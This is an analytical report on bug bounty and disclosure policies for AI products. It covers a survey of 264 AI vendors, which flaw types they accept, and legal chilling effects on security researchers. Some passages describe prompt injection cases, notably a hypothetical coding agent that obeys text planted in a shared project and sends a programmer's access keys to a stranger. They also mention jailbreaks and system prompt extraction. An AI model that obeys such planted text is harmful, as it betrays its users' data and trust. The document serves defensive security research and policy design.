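The scope of a disclosure policy is the set of systems and kinds of flaws that the vendor accepts reports about. Bug hunters rank scope first among their reasons for choosing a program. It is harder to define for AI products than for websites because many model failures are neither clearly vulnerabilities nor clearly harmless.

### Products, flaw types and harms

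A vendor can define scope by asset, naming the systems that researchers may test. Google's main reward program defines it broadly, covering in principle any web service of Google or an Alphabet subsidiary that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Narrower lists can leave out systems that attackers will find anyway. When Microsoft widened its bounty in December 2025, Martin Jartelius of the security company Outpost24 told SiliconANGLE (2025) that careless "de-scoping" was a very common mistake.

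A vendor can also define scope by type of flaw, accepting "prompt injection" or "model theft" and rejecting "jailbreaks". Specialists can read such lists quickly, but whether the policy accepts a finding then depends on which label the finding gets.

Finally, a vendor can define scope by demonstrated harm. In its first scope table for AI, Google (2023) accepted prompt injection into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. It excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session.

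Many policies combine these methods. Under a 2023 rule that TechTarget quotes, OpenAI would not pay for reports about the content of model prompts and responses (a type) unless the issue had a "directly verifiable security impact" (a harm) on an in-scope service (an asset).

### What "out of scope" can mean

"Out of scope" can mean that the vendor won't pay for a report, doesn't want the report, or doesn't authorize the testing. In the earlier model of the decision to report, an unpaid report has an *R* of zero but may still be worth sending to protect users or build the researcher's reputation. An unwanted report has almost no chance of acceptance (*p*). Unauthorized testing raises the chance of legal trouble (*q*), and how much depends on the safe harbor.

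The bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 use "out of scope" in more than one sense. Under the heading "Out of Scope Findings", Anthropic lists findings that it does not reward. These include missing security flags on cookies, which anyone can observe without doing harm, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Anthropic also forbids denial-of-service attacks, but states this only further down. Jailbreaks are out of scope too, yet Anthropic asks researchers to report them by email.

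Under its rules from late 2024, Microsoft paid nothing for AI flaws of low or moderate severity, but it could publicly credit a researcher whose report led to a fix. Tripadvisor calls attacks on its AI systems "ineligible", which could mean unpaid or forbidden. A vendor could avoid this confusion with three lists, headed "We don't pay for these, but please report them", "Please don't send us these" and "Do not test these".

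### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on which flaws AI vendors accept. They began with product lists from the market research firm Gartner in nine AI categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. Grouping the products by company gave them 264 vendors. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI.

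A search of security.txt files, HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Huntr, web search results and the vendors' own sites found 168 policy documents. About 40% of the 264 vendors ran a bug bounty program and 16% ran an unpaid program, while 21 vendors offered only an address or similar contact. For the remaining 96 vendors (36%), the search found no reporting channel. It may have missed a few, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed those too.

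The authors then divided the documents into 1,011 parts, using a scheme of 15 elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, explicitly mentioned AI flaws. From those policies they coded 422 passages by theme. Two authors coded 100 of the passages separately as a check and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and perfect agreement scores 1.)

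The paper traces changes using old versions of the policies from the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs. It counts 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, 57% of which concerned which systems or flaws were in scope. The earliest was an exclusion by Tripadvisor in December 2018. Asana's acceptance of prompt injection came next, but its date is doubtful because the paper gives both March and June 2020, and the term became common only in 2022. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024.

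Vendors sometimes took years to address a known attack in their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by querying it, in 2016. No vendor in the sample stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Anyone who found one in between had to guess how a vendor would classify it.

### Policies that mention AI and policies that don't

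The table gives the share of policies with each element, with the widest gaps first.

| Element | Policies that don't mention AI | Policies that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | 18% | 67% |
| Systems in scope | 49% | 88% |
| Flaws not accepted | 41% | 79% |
| Rules of engagement for testing | 39% | 73% |
| Response commitments | 31% | 65% |
| Flaws accepted | 42% | 56% |
| How the vendor sets rewards | 56% | 69% |
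| Systems out of scope | 38% | 50% |
| Laws to comply with | 36% | 46% |
| Limits on who may take part | 28% | 38% |
| Prohibited actions | 51% | 60% |
| Statement by the company | 92% | 100% |
| Rules on publication | 50% | 56% |
| How to submit a report | 76% | 79% |
| Contact channel | 100% | 100% |

Policies that mention AI are more complete in almost every respect, but adding a sentence about AI probably doesn't cause the difference. Large model providers have lawyers and security staff who can write long policies. The policies that don't mention AI also include 21 from vendors that publish only a contact, which are unlikely to contain a safe harbor. But excluding all 21 would raise the share with a safe harbor only from 18% to about 22%.

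Among policies that mention AI, 79% list flaws that the vendor rejects and 56% list flaws that it accepts, so a researcher is more likely to learn which flaws a vendor rejects than which it accepts.

Few programs publish what they pay for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 that did. Of these, 20 used the same pay scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

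### Which flaws vendors accept

The 48 policies name or describe AI flaws 140 times. The table counts how often vendors accept each type.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data access (reaching data without permission) | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Authorization (acting beyond one's permissions) | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Authentication (getting past a login) | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
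| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| System integrity | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Supply chain (flaws in components from others) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Inference (deducing private data from a model's answers) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Adversarial example (altered input that causes an error) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Policy violations | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
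| Data leakage | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Resource consumption | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Other | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

The paper gives different percentages in different passages, with 17% and 14% for hallucination and 45% and 42% for harmful output. The counts support 14% for hallucination and 45% for harmful output.

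Vendors almost always accept flaws that they describe by the security property at stake, such as access to data (29 of 32 mentions are in scope). They accept 40 of 58 mentions of named attacks on models, such as prompt injection, and 25 of 50 mentions of the remaining types, which mostly concern what a model produces. Researchers can often describe the same finding in more than one way. For example, if a planted sentence makes an agent reveal a stranger's files, a researcher could report it as prompt injection or as unauthorized data access. Judging by these counts, she should probably lead with the data access, although they don't prove that the label would change any vendor's decision.

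These shares cover only the vendors that mention a given type of flaw. Of all 264 vendors, 10 (about 4%) accept prompt injection. The counts are also small. If two more of the 11 vendors that mention jailbreaks accepted them, the rate would rise from 27% to 45%.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 *proactive* vendors make clear how they handle AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face, explain what they accept and often provide examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaw types to an existing policy with little explanation. The other eight, among them OpenAI and GitHub, gave researchers a separate, unpaid way to report AI issues outside the main program.

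The 115 *silent* vendors, including Zoom, Samsung and Cursor, have a reporting channel but haven't updated their policies for AI. Bounty platforms host 49 of these policies, and their reporting forms may offer an AI category, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor accepts it. A silent vendor may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, for example, has patched one that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent.

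Of the 103 *restrictive* vendors, 96 have no channel and only seven expressly refuse AI reports. Skroutz, a shopping site, excludes its chatbot, and the bank Nubank calls its exclusion temporary. The label is somewhat misleading because it groups a young company that has never thought about disclosure with one that has decided against AI reports. The boundaries are also approximate, since the seven refusals and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, five more than the number of vendors whose policies mention AI.

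The study examined policies but not the reports vendors received, so it can't show that proactive vendors receive more reports of flaws or that a silent policy reduces the number of reports. The scope of ten private programs was also unavailable. The sample overrepresents established companies, so the share of all AI vendors with a disclosure policy is probably lower than 64%.

### Vendors' reasons for excluding flaws

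Eight vendors excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven did so because they expected models to behave that way. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said the flaws could not be patched.

Lack of impact is often a good reason for a policy to exclude a flaw. Google excludes jailbreaks on the ground that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning is fair when someone persuades a chatbot to swear at her, but poor when a jailbreak yields instructions for a biological weapon, since the victims would be people outside the session.

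Whether a behavior is "expected" depends on whose expectations are used. Engineers know that language models sometimes follow instructions in text they should only read, but a programmer who asks an agent to summarize a file doesn't expect it to follow instructions in the file. Excluding a behavior as "expected" is more convincing when the user has chosen it, as in Anthropic's rule on letting Claude Code edit files without asking. Even then, the user may not have realized that other software would run the edited files.

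Poor reproducibility makes a report harder to check, but an unreliable attack can still be dangerous. If an attack works with probability *s* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*

An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, so an attacker who can plant text where thousands of agents will read it doesn't need a reliable attack.

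A threshold such as OpenAI's 50% success rate for prompt injection is clear, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts. In ten attempts, an attack that works 60% of the time would succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of tests, while one that works 40% of the time would succeed at least five times in about 37% of tests. Fifty attempts would cut these error rates to roughly 6% and 10%. A better rule would set the number of attempts and accept a lower success rate when the harm is severe.

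When people say a flaw can't be fixed, they usually mean in the model rather than in the product around it. A vendor may be unable to stop a model from ever obeying text planted by an attacker, but it can limit which files the agent reads, ask the user before the agent sends anything, or remove the agent's access to passwords. Even when none of this works, users can act on a warning. GitHub says it accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. That is reasonable if users know about the trade-off, because they bear the risk.

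### Whether model behavior suits a bounty

Google and OpenAI have both argued that bounties suit software bugs better than model behavior. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google says its program is mainly for reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse, and that it doesn't consider a reward program right for content issues. It prefers that users report content issues through a function in each product, with details of the model and context. OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs".

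Vendors have good reasons to exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations from bounty programs. A bounty program pays once for each distinct problem, and a software fix usually closes the problem. With a jailbreak, hundreds of wordings may exploit one weakness. A vendor that paid $500 for each of 300 wordings would spend $150,000 and might learn of only one weakness. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something false, so a bounty on hallucinations would attract far more reports than a security team could read. Retraining a model to fix one answer may also make others worse.

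But these arguments are about payment and don't justify refusing reports. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents involving vendors in their sample, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it may overstate the share of newsworthy harms. Still, a vendor that wants to know about these problems needs a way to receive reports of them. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated safety reporting and monitoring rather than rewards for every kind of flaw. Longpre and colleagues go further with their own reporting system, which accepts every kind of flaw and sorts reports using a few questions at the start.

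Vendors also pay for jailbreaks when they can define them narrowly. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an invite-only program, begun in May 2025, to stress-test the filters on one of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers one model in one product and requires a single prompt that gets the model to answer five questions about biological safety. Because the target is so specific, OpenAI can tell when someone has hit it. The difficulty with a general jailbreak bounty therefore seems to be defining and counting successes.

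A researcher whose jailbreak falls outside a lab's public program can submit it to 0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla. 0DIN accepts flaws in many companies' models, although each model has its own exclusions. It lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safeguards.

### A coding agent that leaks data

Suppose a small company sells a coding agent built on a large lab's model. A stranger plants text in a shared project, and when a programmer opens the project, the agent sends her access keys to the stranger. The company's response could depend entirely on how it worded its scope, as these invented clauses illustrate. The last column covers a milder case, in which the planted text only makes the agent write rude comments into the code.

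| Clause | Agent sends the keys | Agent writes rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| "You may test our desktop agent." | In scope | In scope, though the vendor may close it as harmless |
| "We accept prompt injection but not jailbreaks." | In scope, if the vendor agrees on the label | In scope on the same condition |
| "Issues with model prompts and responses are out of scope." | Probably out of scope | Out of scope |
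| "We accept attacks that send a user's data to an outsider without her approval." | In scope | Out of scope |

A researcher can learn from the product list where to look, but not how serious a flaw must be. The list also works badly when one company's agent runs on another company's model. If she reports a flaw to the lab, the lab may reply that the agent isn't its product, while the tool maker may blame the lab's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in the tool maker's position either forward such reports or disclose whose models they use.

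One list of flaw types covers the leak and the other excludes it, because one is organized by attack and the other by the part of the system that failed. The harm clause separates the serious case from the trivial one without any argument about labels, but it requires the researcher to prove the harm. If she has shown that the agent obeys planted text but hasn't found a way to get data out, the clause excludes her report, even though an attacker might find one soon.

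The best clause would probably combine the methods: "We accept any attack on our desktop or command-line agent in which outside text could make it disclose data or take an action the user did not approve. Prompt injection is one example. You need not complete the attack if you can explain how it would work." The last sentence would attract some speculative reports, but researchers would not have to steal data to prove that a flaw exists.

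### Current policies of six vendors

OpenAI's public safety bounty, announced on March 25, 2026, comes close to a harm clause. It accepts attacks in which planted text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the coding agent Codex and the Atlas browser among the covered products. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI decides case by case and looks for a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. In 2023 it had excluded model safety issues partly because they lacked such remedies, so a researcher who can propose one can now submit such a flaw for consideration. The program would cover the leak if the agent were OpenAI's own, but probably not if another company had built the agent on an OpenAI model. OpenAI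 later raised its bounties, with rewards of up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

Anthropic's rules of May 7, 2026 cover vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and exclude issues with model content and responses. A leak through Claude Code involves both, because the model's response causes it and the product's permissions make it harmful. Anthropic would probably accept a report of such a leak, since the rules discuss bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt as vulnerabilities. The rules also treat flaws in a preview or beta feature as less important during its first month, which is unfortunate for agent security if companies release agents' new abilities as previews or betas.

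Google replaced its earlier AI rules with a dedicated program in October 2025. Two of its managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. News coverage of the new rules still differed on prompt injections. SecurityWeek reported that they were out of scope, while TechRadar listed them among the flaws covered. The accounts probably differ because Google judges an attack by its effect. It accepts attacks that leak sensitive data or change a victim's account, so it would probably accept an injection that leaks keys and reject one that only produces rude text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that researchers must verify their findings and describe a clear threat in plain language. Scope can also shrink suddenly. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to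 freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its separate open-source program in October 2026 after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions.

Microsoft grades prompt injection by its result. Its severity guide, as of June 2026, rates an injection "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything, and "important" if the user must click something. The leaking agent would get one of these grades, depending on whether opening the project counts as a click. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, without severity grades. It welcomes reports of such content, except child sexual abuse material, which it directs to other channels.

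Vendors also disagree about simpler findings, so a researcher can't assume that one vendor's answer applies to another. Many products give their model hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, which users can sometimes extract. Microsoft doesn't consider extraction a vulnerability. In 2023, Google accepted it only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still had that condition in March 2025. 0DIN pays $100 for extracting the system prompt of some models.

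The two agent-tool vendors, Cursor and GitHub, give less guidance. Cursor's policy did not mention AI when Piao and colleagues examined it in 2025. Read literally, its general exclusion of problems caused by malicious project files would rule out the leaking agent, regardless of how many keys the agent sent. GitHub directed AI issues to a separate channel at the time of the study. It has since split its bounty into a public and a private program (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, July 2026). Researchers outside the private program may find it harder to know what GitHub accepts.

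### Agent flaws that vendors rejected

Several vendors have turned down reports of agent flaws because they regarded the behavior as known, intended or the user's responsibility, as Microsoft did with Tenable's report and Cursor with Mindgard's. GitHub at first turned down a report from Aonan Guan, who had hidden instructions where its agent would read them but a person would not. According to The Next Web, GitHub called the finding a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, but later paid him. The two reasons are hard to reconcile, though GitHub may have meant that it knew about prompt injection in general but couldn't reproduce this particular attack.

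Vendors have reason to treat prompt injection in general as a known weakness. The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis that covered 78 studies and found every tested coding agent vulnerable to it. A vendor may therefore learn little from another demonstration that an agent can obey planted text. A report that traces a new path from the planted text to a user's keys is much more useful, because the vendor can block that path. A policy that excludes "known prompt injection issues" without distinguishing between the two will discourage both kinds of report.

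Anthropic accepted Guan's report of a flaw in Anthropic's own agent and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, but its only public response was to update its documentation. It paid him $100. Its later rules, from May 2026, set the same amount as the standard payment for a report that leads Anthropic to document a security risk. Anthropic may have paid Guan on the same basis, which would mean it judged the flaw critical but handled it as something to warn users about.

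These cases are known because the researchers published them, and researchers have more reason to publish when a vendor rejects their report than when it quietly fixes the flaw. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often vendors reject agent flaws. They do suggest that it would be useful for any agent's policy to state who is responsible when the agent reads a stranger's text. Microsoft and Cursor both decided this only after a researcher had investigated a flaw.

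## The chilling effect of legal threats

Some researchers never report flaws to vendors because they fear a lawsuit, a prosecution or the loss of an account. A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful, useful activity because they fear legal or other punishment. The concept entered US constitutional law in the early 1950s, according to NUS Computing's *The Chilling Effect of Anti-Hacking Laws* (2026).

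Legal threats have a chilling effect when they silence someone who would have reported a flaw if she had been sure that nobody would punish her. Suppose three people notice that a coding agent obeys text planted in a project file, and none of them tells the vendor. Only the graduate student's silence is a chilling effect, because she has tested the agent on her own machine and wants the vendor to fix it, but is afraid of being sued. A hobbyist means to report the flaw, then starts a new job and loses interest. A thief had hoped to steal passwords this way but decides not to risk prison, so the law has deterred a crime, as it should.

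This definition is harder to apply to contracts. If the usage terms forbid testing, the student has broken her contract even though she harmed nobody, so her activity was not lawful in every sense. Pisaniello and colleagues still treat contracts as a source of chilling, which seems reasonable when the research would have helped the company's own users.

### Why chilling is hard to measure

An unreported flaw leaves no record with the vendor. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that a researcher may not know exactly why she dropped a project. Legal worries can combine with a lack of time and a dull target, and she may be unable to separate their effects.

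Opponents of legal reform have cited the lack of documented cases of deterred research as an argument against it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2014 comments on a proposed exemption for security research, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that supporters had offered very little evidence of researchers declining to test products because of the ban.

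*The Cyber* (2017), a white paper from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), calls prosecutions for security research extremely rare and names only one. This may be because prosecutors leave researchers alone, or because researchers avoid anything that could get them prosecuted. CDT had no clear figures on investigations, but researchers told it that they considered both criminal and civil risk when deciding what to study.

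Public lists of threats are also incomplete. *Research Threats*, an archive on the advocacy group disclose.io's website, listed 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026, but it won't include researchers who give in quietly. People also disagree about what counts as a threat. In May 2026, after a researcher published unpatched Windows flaws, a Microsoft statement mentioned the company's Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement. Some security researchers took this as a threat. Microsoft later said it did not intend to pursue legal action solely for legitimate research. The archive includes the episode, which is useful for studying chilling effects because researchers act on what they think a statement means.

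Another entry in the archive concerns four students who emailed FreeHour, the maker of a student timetable app, about vulnerabilities. They gave the company 90 days before they would publish, and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. FreeHour said its lawyers advised it to tell the police because of the request for payment and the "90 day ultimatum". Police then raided the homes of three of the students. Publication deadlines and questions about rewards are routine in bug bounty programs, and clear published rules on both might have prevented the misunderstanding.

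### What researchers gave up

Interviewers can ask about work that was never published. Besides the 36 researchers, Park and Thomas interviewed eight lawyers and other professionals who have together supported thousands of researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. According to *Above the Parapets*, a post on disclose.io's blog, the interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026.

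Some of the researchers avoided a whole area of research, leaving any flaws there for somebody else to find, possibly an attacker. Others withdrew at the last step, including one who said, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." A withdrawn talk may do less damage than an unreported flaw if the vendor already knows about the problem, but other vendors lose the chance to check their own products.

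Pisaniello and colleagues list contract law as the most common legal risk, followed by the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and fraud. A company may allege defamation when a researcher publishes an unflattering finding. A researcher may also face a fraud claim for opening an account under a false identity, for instance to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people.

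Almost every product comes with a contract, so researchers run into contracts constantly. Contract law also lets a company threaten a researcher who has criticized its product without having to persuade a prosecutor. But the ranking doesn't mean that contract law does the most harm. Criminal charges are rare but can ruin a career, and one interviewee spent many months in jail.

A legal threat can harm a researcher even if it has little legal basis and the company never acts on it. One interviewee, threatened over research done in graduate school, could not eat and lost weight. A lawyer told Park and Thomas that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a vendor back down. If many threats are bluffs, their effect depends a great deal on whether the researcher can afford a lawyer. Universities don't always provide that help, because their lawyers represent the university. Interviewees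 who had worked in both settings generally felt better protected in industry.

### Stockpiled flaws

Some interviewees kept the vulnerabilities they found because they were afraid to disclose them. Pisaniello and colleagues call this *stockpiling*. It is worse for users than when a researcher stops looking for flaws, because the researcher now has a working attack that the vendor doesn't know about. Thieves may steal it, and criminals or governments may try to buy it or force the researcher to hand it over.

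*Above the Parapets* reports that three interviewees described offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. Pisaniello and colleagues quote one who had been approached by a stranger and thought seriously about moving the whole family to a better neighborhood, but did not sell. The blog post says stockpiling happens "at scale", but the interviews can't support that because everyone interviewed had already run into legal risk.

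Stockpiling also changes the model of the decision to report, in which staying silent was worth nothing. In that example, a credible safe harbor made reporting worth $200 to the researcher. If she is willing to sell the flaw and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a buyer who would pay $500,000, keeping it is worth $500 to her on average, so she has more to gain by staying silent even with the safe harbor. Most researchers would probably refuse to sell, but for those who might, removing the legal risk may not be enough to get them to report.

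AI tools make it more dangerous for researchers to stay silent about a flaw, because an attacker is more likely to find the same flaw independently. *Above the Parapets* cites Anthropic's report that it had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of those vulnerabilities had been fixed at the time.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher who fears a lawsuit can ask the company for permission before testing its product. To find out how companies respond, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues worked with two academics and two independent researchers, who emailed 75 makers of consumer software and electronics. Each email asked for permission to test one named product. Three of the four researchers followed up unanswered emails with a registered letter to the company's legal department.

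The problem the study was meant to investigate also affected its recruitment. Three other researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies that they dealt with or that funded their work.

| | Academics | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies approached | 38 | 37 |
| Companies that replied | 30 | 6 |
| Companies left after exclusions | 33 | 20 |
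| Companies that gave permission | 13 | 2 |
| Permission rate after exclusions | 39% | 10% |
| Permission rate among all companies approached | 34% | 5% |

The analysis excluded 16 companies that may never have received the request and six whose exchanges the team had to end, usually because the company insisted on a phone call. Among the remaining companies, the difference between academics and independents had a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the type of researcher made no difference. The gap is wider across all 75 companies.

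It is less clear that a university affiliation caused the difference. Only four people made the requests, and the two academics were prominent, with over 150 papers between them. The academics also approached more companies with a published disclosure policy (15 of their 33, against 3 of the independents' 20). Companies with a policy gave permission more often than those without one, which may account for part of the academics' success, although the gap was not statistically significant. Mentioning the DMCA in the request made no significant difference.

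Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 imposed conditions. Twelve asked to be told about the findings in advance, and one of these wanted at least 60 days' notice before publication. Four asked for editorial control over the published report, and two required a nondisclosure agreement. Permission that lets a company edit the paper may be little more useful to an academic than a refusal.

The study measured whether companies would give permission, not whether they would sue. Many of the companies that ignored a stranger's email would probably have ignored the research too. But silence leaves the researcher with the same legal risk as before, and a refusal may make her position worse, because she can no longer claim she thought the company wouldn't mind. A disclosure policy avoids this problem because she can read what the company permits instead of asking. At least one company in the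 study replied that its bug bounty policy already covered the request.

### Three surveys and the 60% figure

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed researchers about legal threats. The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* and *Under Pressure*, by the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026), each report a survey with related questions. The surveys' headline figures range from 22% to 60%, largely because their respondents and questions differed.

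| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 vulnerability researchers | Has anyone threatened you with legal action over your research? | 22% yes |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | The same 110 | Have you ever feared legal action over it? | 49% yes |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | The same 110 | Have legal concerns led you not to study a target? | Over 38% agreed |
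| NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group | 414 researchers | What reasons for hesitation occur to you when you consider reporting? | 60% chose the threat of legal action |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers | Have you received a legal threat? | 52% yes |

The 60% figure is a working group's finding, not an official government estimate. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, convened companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to discuss vulnerability disclosure, and the participants released the survey on December 15, 2016, according to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*. Advocates can easily misread the figure as the share of researchers who don't report flaws because of the law.

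The questionnaire asked people which "reasons for hesitation" occurred to them when they considered whether to report a vulnerability, and allowed multiple answers. One option was concern about threats of legal action. The working group's summary recast this as a reason that researchers "might not work with a vendor", which sounds closer to not reporting at all than to hesitating. The report later says that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but may lead researchers to depart from their usual practice.

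Answers to another question support the milder reading. About 92% of respondents said they typically reported to the vendor or a third party, 4% typically went public, and only 4% typically told nobody. If everyone answered both questions, about 250 people worried about legal threats and about 17 usually stayed silent, so most of those who worried usually reported anyway. They may still have kept some flaws to themselves, because the question covered only their typical behavior. The working group also expected its respondents to have some experience with disclosure already, so the survey would have missed many people who had given up on reporting.

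The survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues comes closer to measuring the chilling effect. About half of the respondents had feared legal action, and just over half of those had changed or abandoned a project as a result, or about 26% of all respondents. Yet over 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target, including a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action. Perhaps this quarter avoided risky targets so routinely that they never felt afraid, but the discrepancy shows that the measured size of the effect depends on how the question is asked.

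The survey also listed four other reasons for passing over a target, such as an unpopular product or a lack of data. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with legal concerns as a reason than with these others, but they were also slightly more likely to disagree strongly. Legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others. In written comments, one respondent reported having "sat on a vuln for a decade", while another had responded to a threat by doing the opposite of what the company wanted.

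Only 8% of the 1,369 people invited completed this survey, and those with a legal grievance may have been more likely to respond. The 22% figure for threats received may therefore be too high for everyone invited. In the unlikely case that no nonrespondent had ever received a threat, the rate would be about 2%.

The rate of threats was 22% in a 2017 survey and 52% in a 2026 survey, but this difference doesn't establish that threats more than doubled, because the surveys recruited people differently. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited people to answer questions about the challenges of vulnerability research, while Doe and Whittaker publicly announced a survey about threats, which probably attracted people who had received them.

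Doe and Whittaker found that 63% of the respondents who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Many people receive a threat only after they have contacted a company or published something, and the most cautious researchers have already dropped out by then, so this figure doesn't show that threats usually fail. In the full sample, which included 22 journalists, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, but that figure includes threats from criminals.

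Some of the legal risk may have declined since the older surveys. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao and Sellars (2025) write that the long-discussed risks are now better understood and in some respects considerably lower. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers doubted the improvements would last, because many rest on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. Fear can persist after the risk has fallen, so a vendor that never intends to sue may still need to tell researchers that.

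### Hacking forums before and after a 2009 law

*Chilling Effect of the Enforcement of Computer Misuse Act* (Wang, Geng and Kim, 2023) examines what people did when the law changed, whereas surveys and interviews rely on people's own explanations for their behavior. In February 2009, China made it a crime to supply programs for breaking into computers. The law did not target ordinary discussion of how attacks work or how to fix vulnerabilities, so a fall in such discussion could indicate a chilling effect.

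The researchers compared two Chinese forums with an English-language forum outside the law's reach. They collected over 250,000 threads by more than 50,000 users from May 2007 to March 2011, and used machine learning to identify the threads about security. Before the law, security discussion on the Chinese and English forums rose and fell together. Afterwards it declined on all three, with the average number of security threads per user per week falling by 83% on the Chinese forums and by 55% on the English one.

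The estimated effect on individual users was far smaller. According to NUS Computing's summary, it was a fraction of a percent across all users and about 1% among those who had actively contributed security content before the law. In models that accounted for regular contributors' tendency to keep contributing, the estimate was nearly 2%.

These estimates are small partly because most users rarely started security threads to begin with. Before the law, the average user of the Chinese forums started 0.0012 a week, or about one every 16 years. The English forum was about 30 times as active per user and lost more threads per user, although its percentage fall was smaller. The finding therefore depends on how one adjusts for the differences between the forums. Wang, Geng and Kim matched users with similar posting histories and controlled for worldwide interest in security, which helps, but two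 Chinese forums and one English one are a narrow basis for a general estimate.

Newcomers and occasional contributors cut back on posting the most, while veterans changed little. The effect was slightly stronger for people asking questions than for people sharing solutions. Users whose security threads had drawn replies were less likely to stop posting, perhaps because the replies reassured them that the subject was acceptable. Those who kept posting began to write more like professional security reports, as if to show their good intentions.

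According to NUS Computing, the forums changed their guidelines, removed ambiguous old material and tightened moderation to match the law. If moderators also removed lawful threads or discouraged people from starting them, some of the decline reflects caution by the forums rather than by their users. This could also explain part of the difference between newcomers and veterans, since newcomers are less likely to know a forum's rules.

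### How a small average fits with severe cases

An average effect of 1% or 2% can be consistent with some people losing weight, abandoning their research or hiding flaws for years, because a small average can include large effects on a few people. Suppose 1,000 people each post once a month, and a new law frightens 20 of them into stopping. Total posting falls by 2%, just as it would if all 1,000 posted 2% less. An interviewer who looks for people with experience of legal risk will mostly meet the 20 who stopped.

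The available evidence suggests that the chilling effect is concentrated among certain researchers. On the forums, newcomers reacted much more than veterans, and in the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, opinions about legal risk clustered at the extremes. The interviews add another affected group, established researchers who had run into legal trouble. Veterans on the forums may have carried on because most of them had never received a threat.

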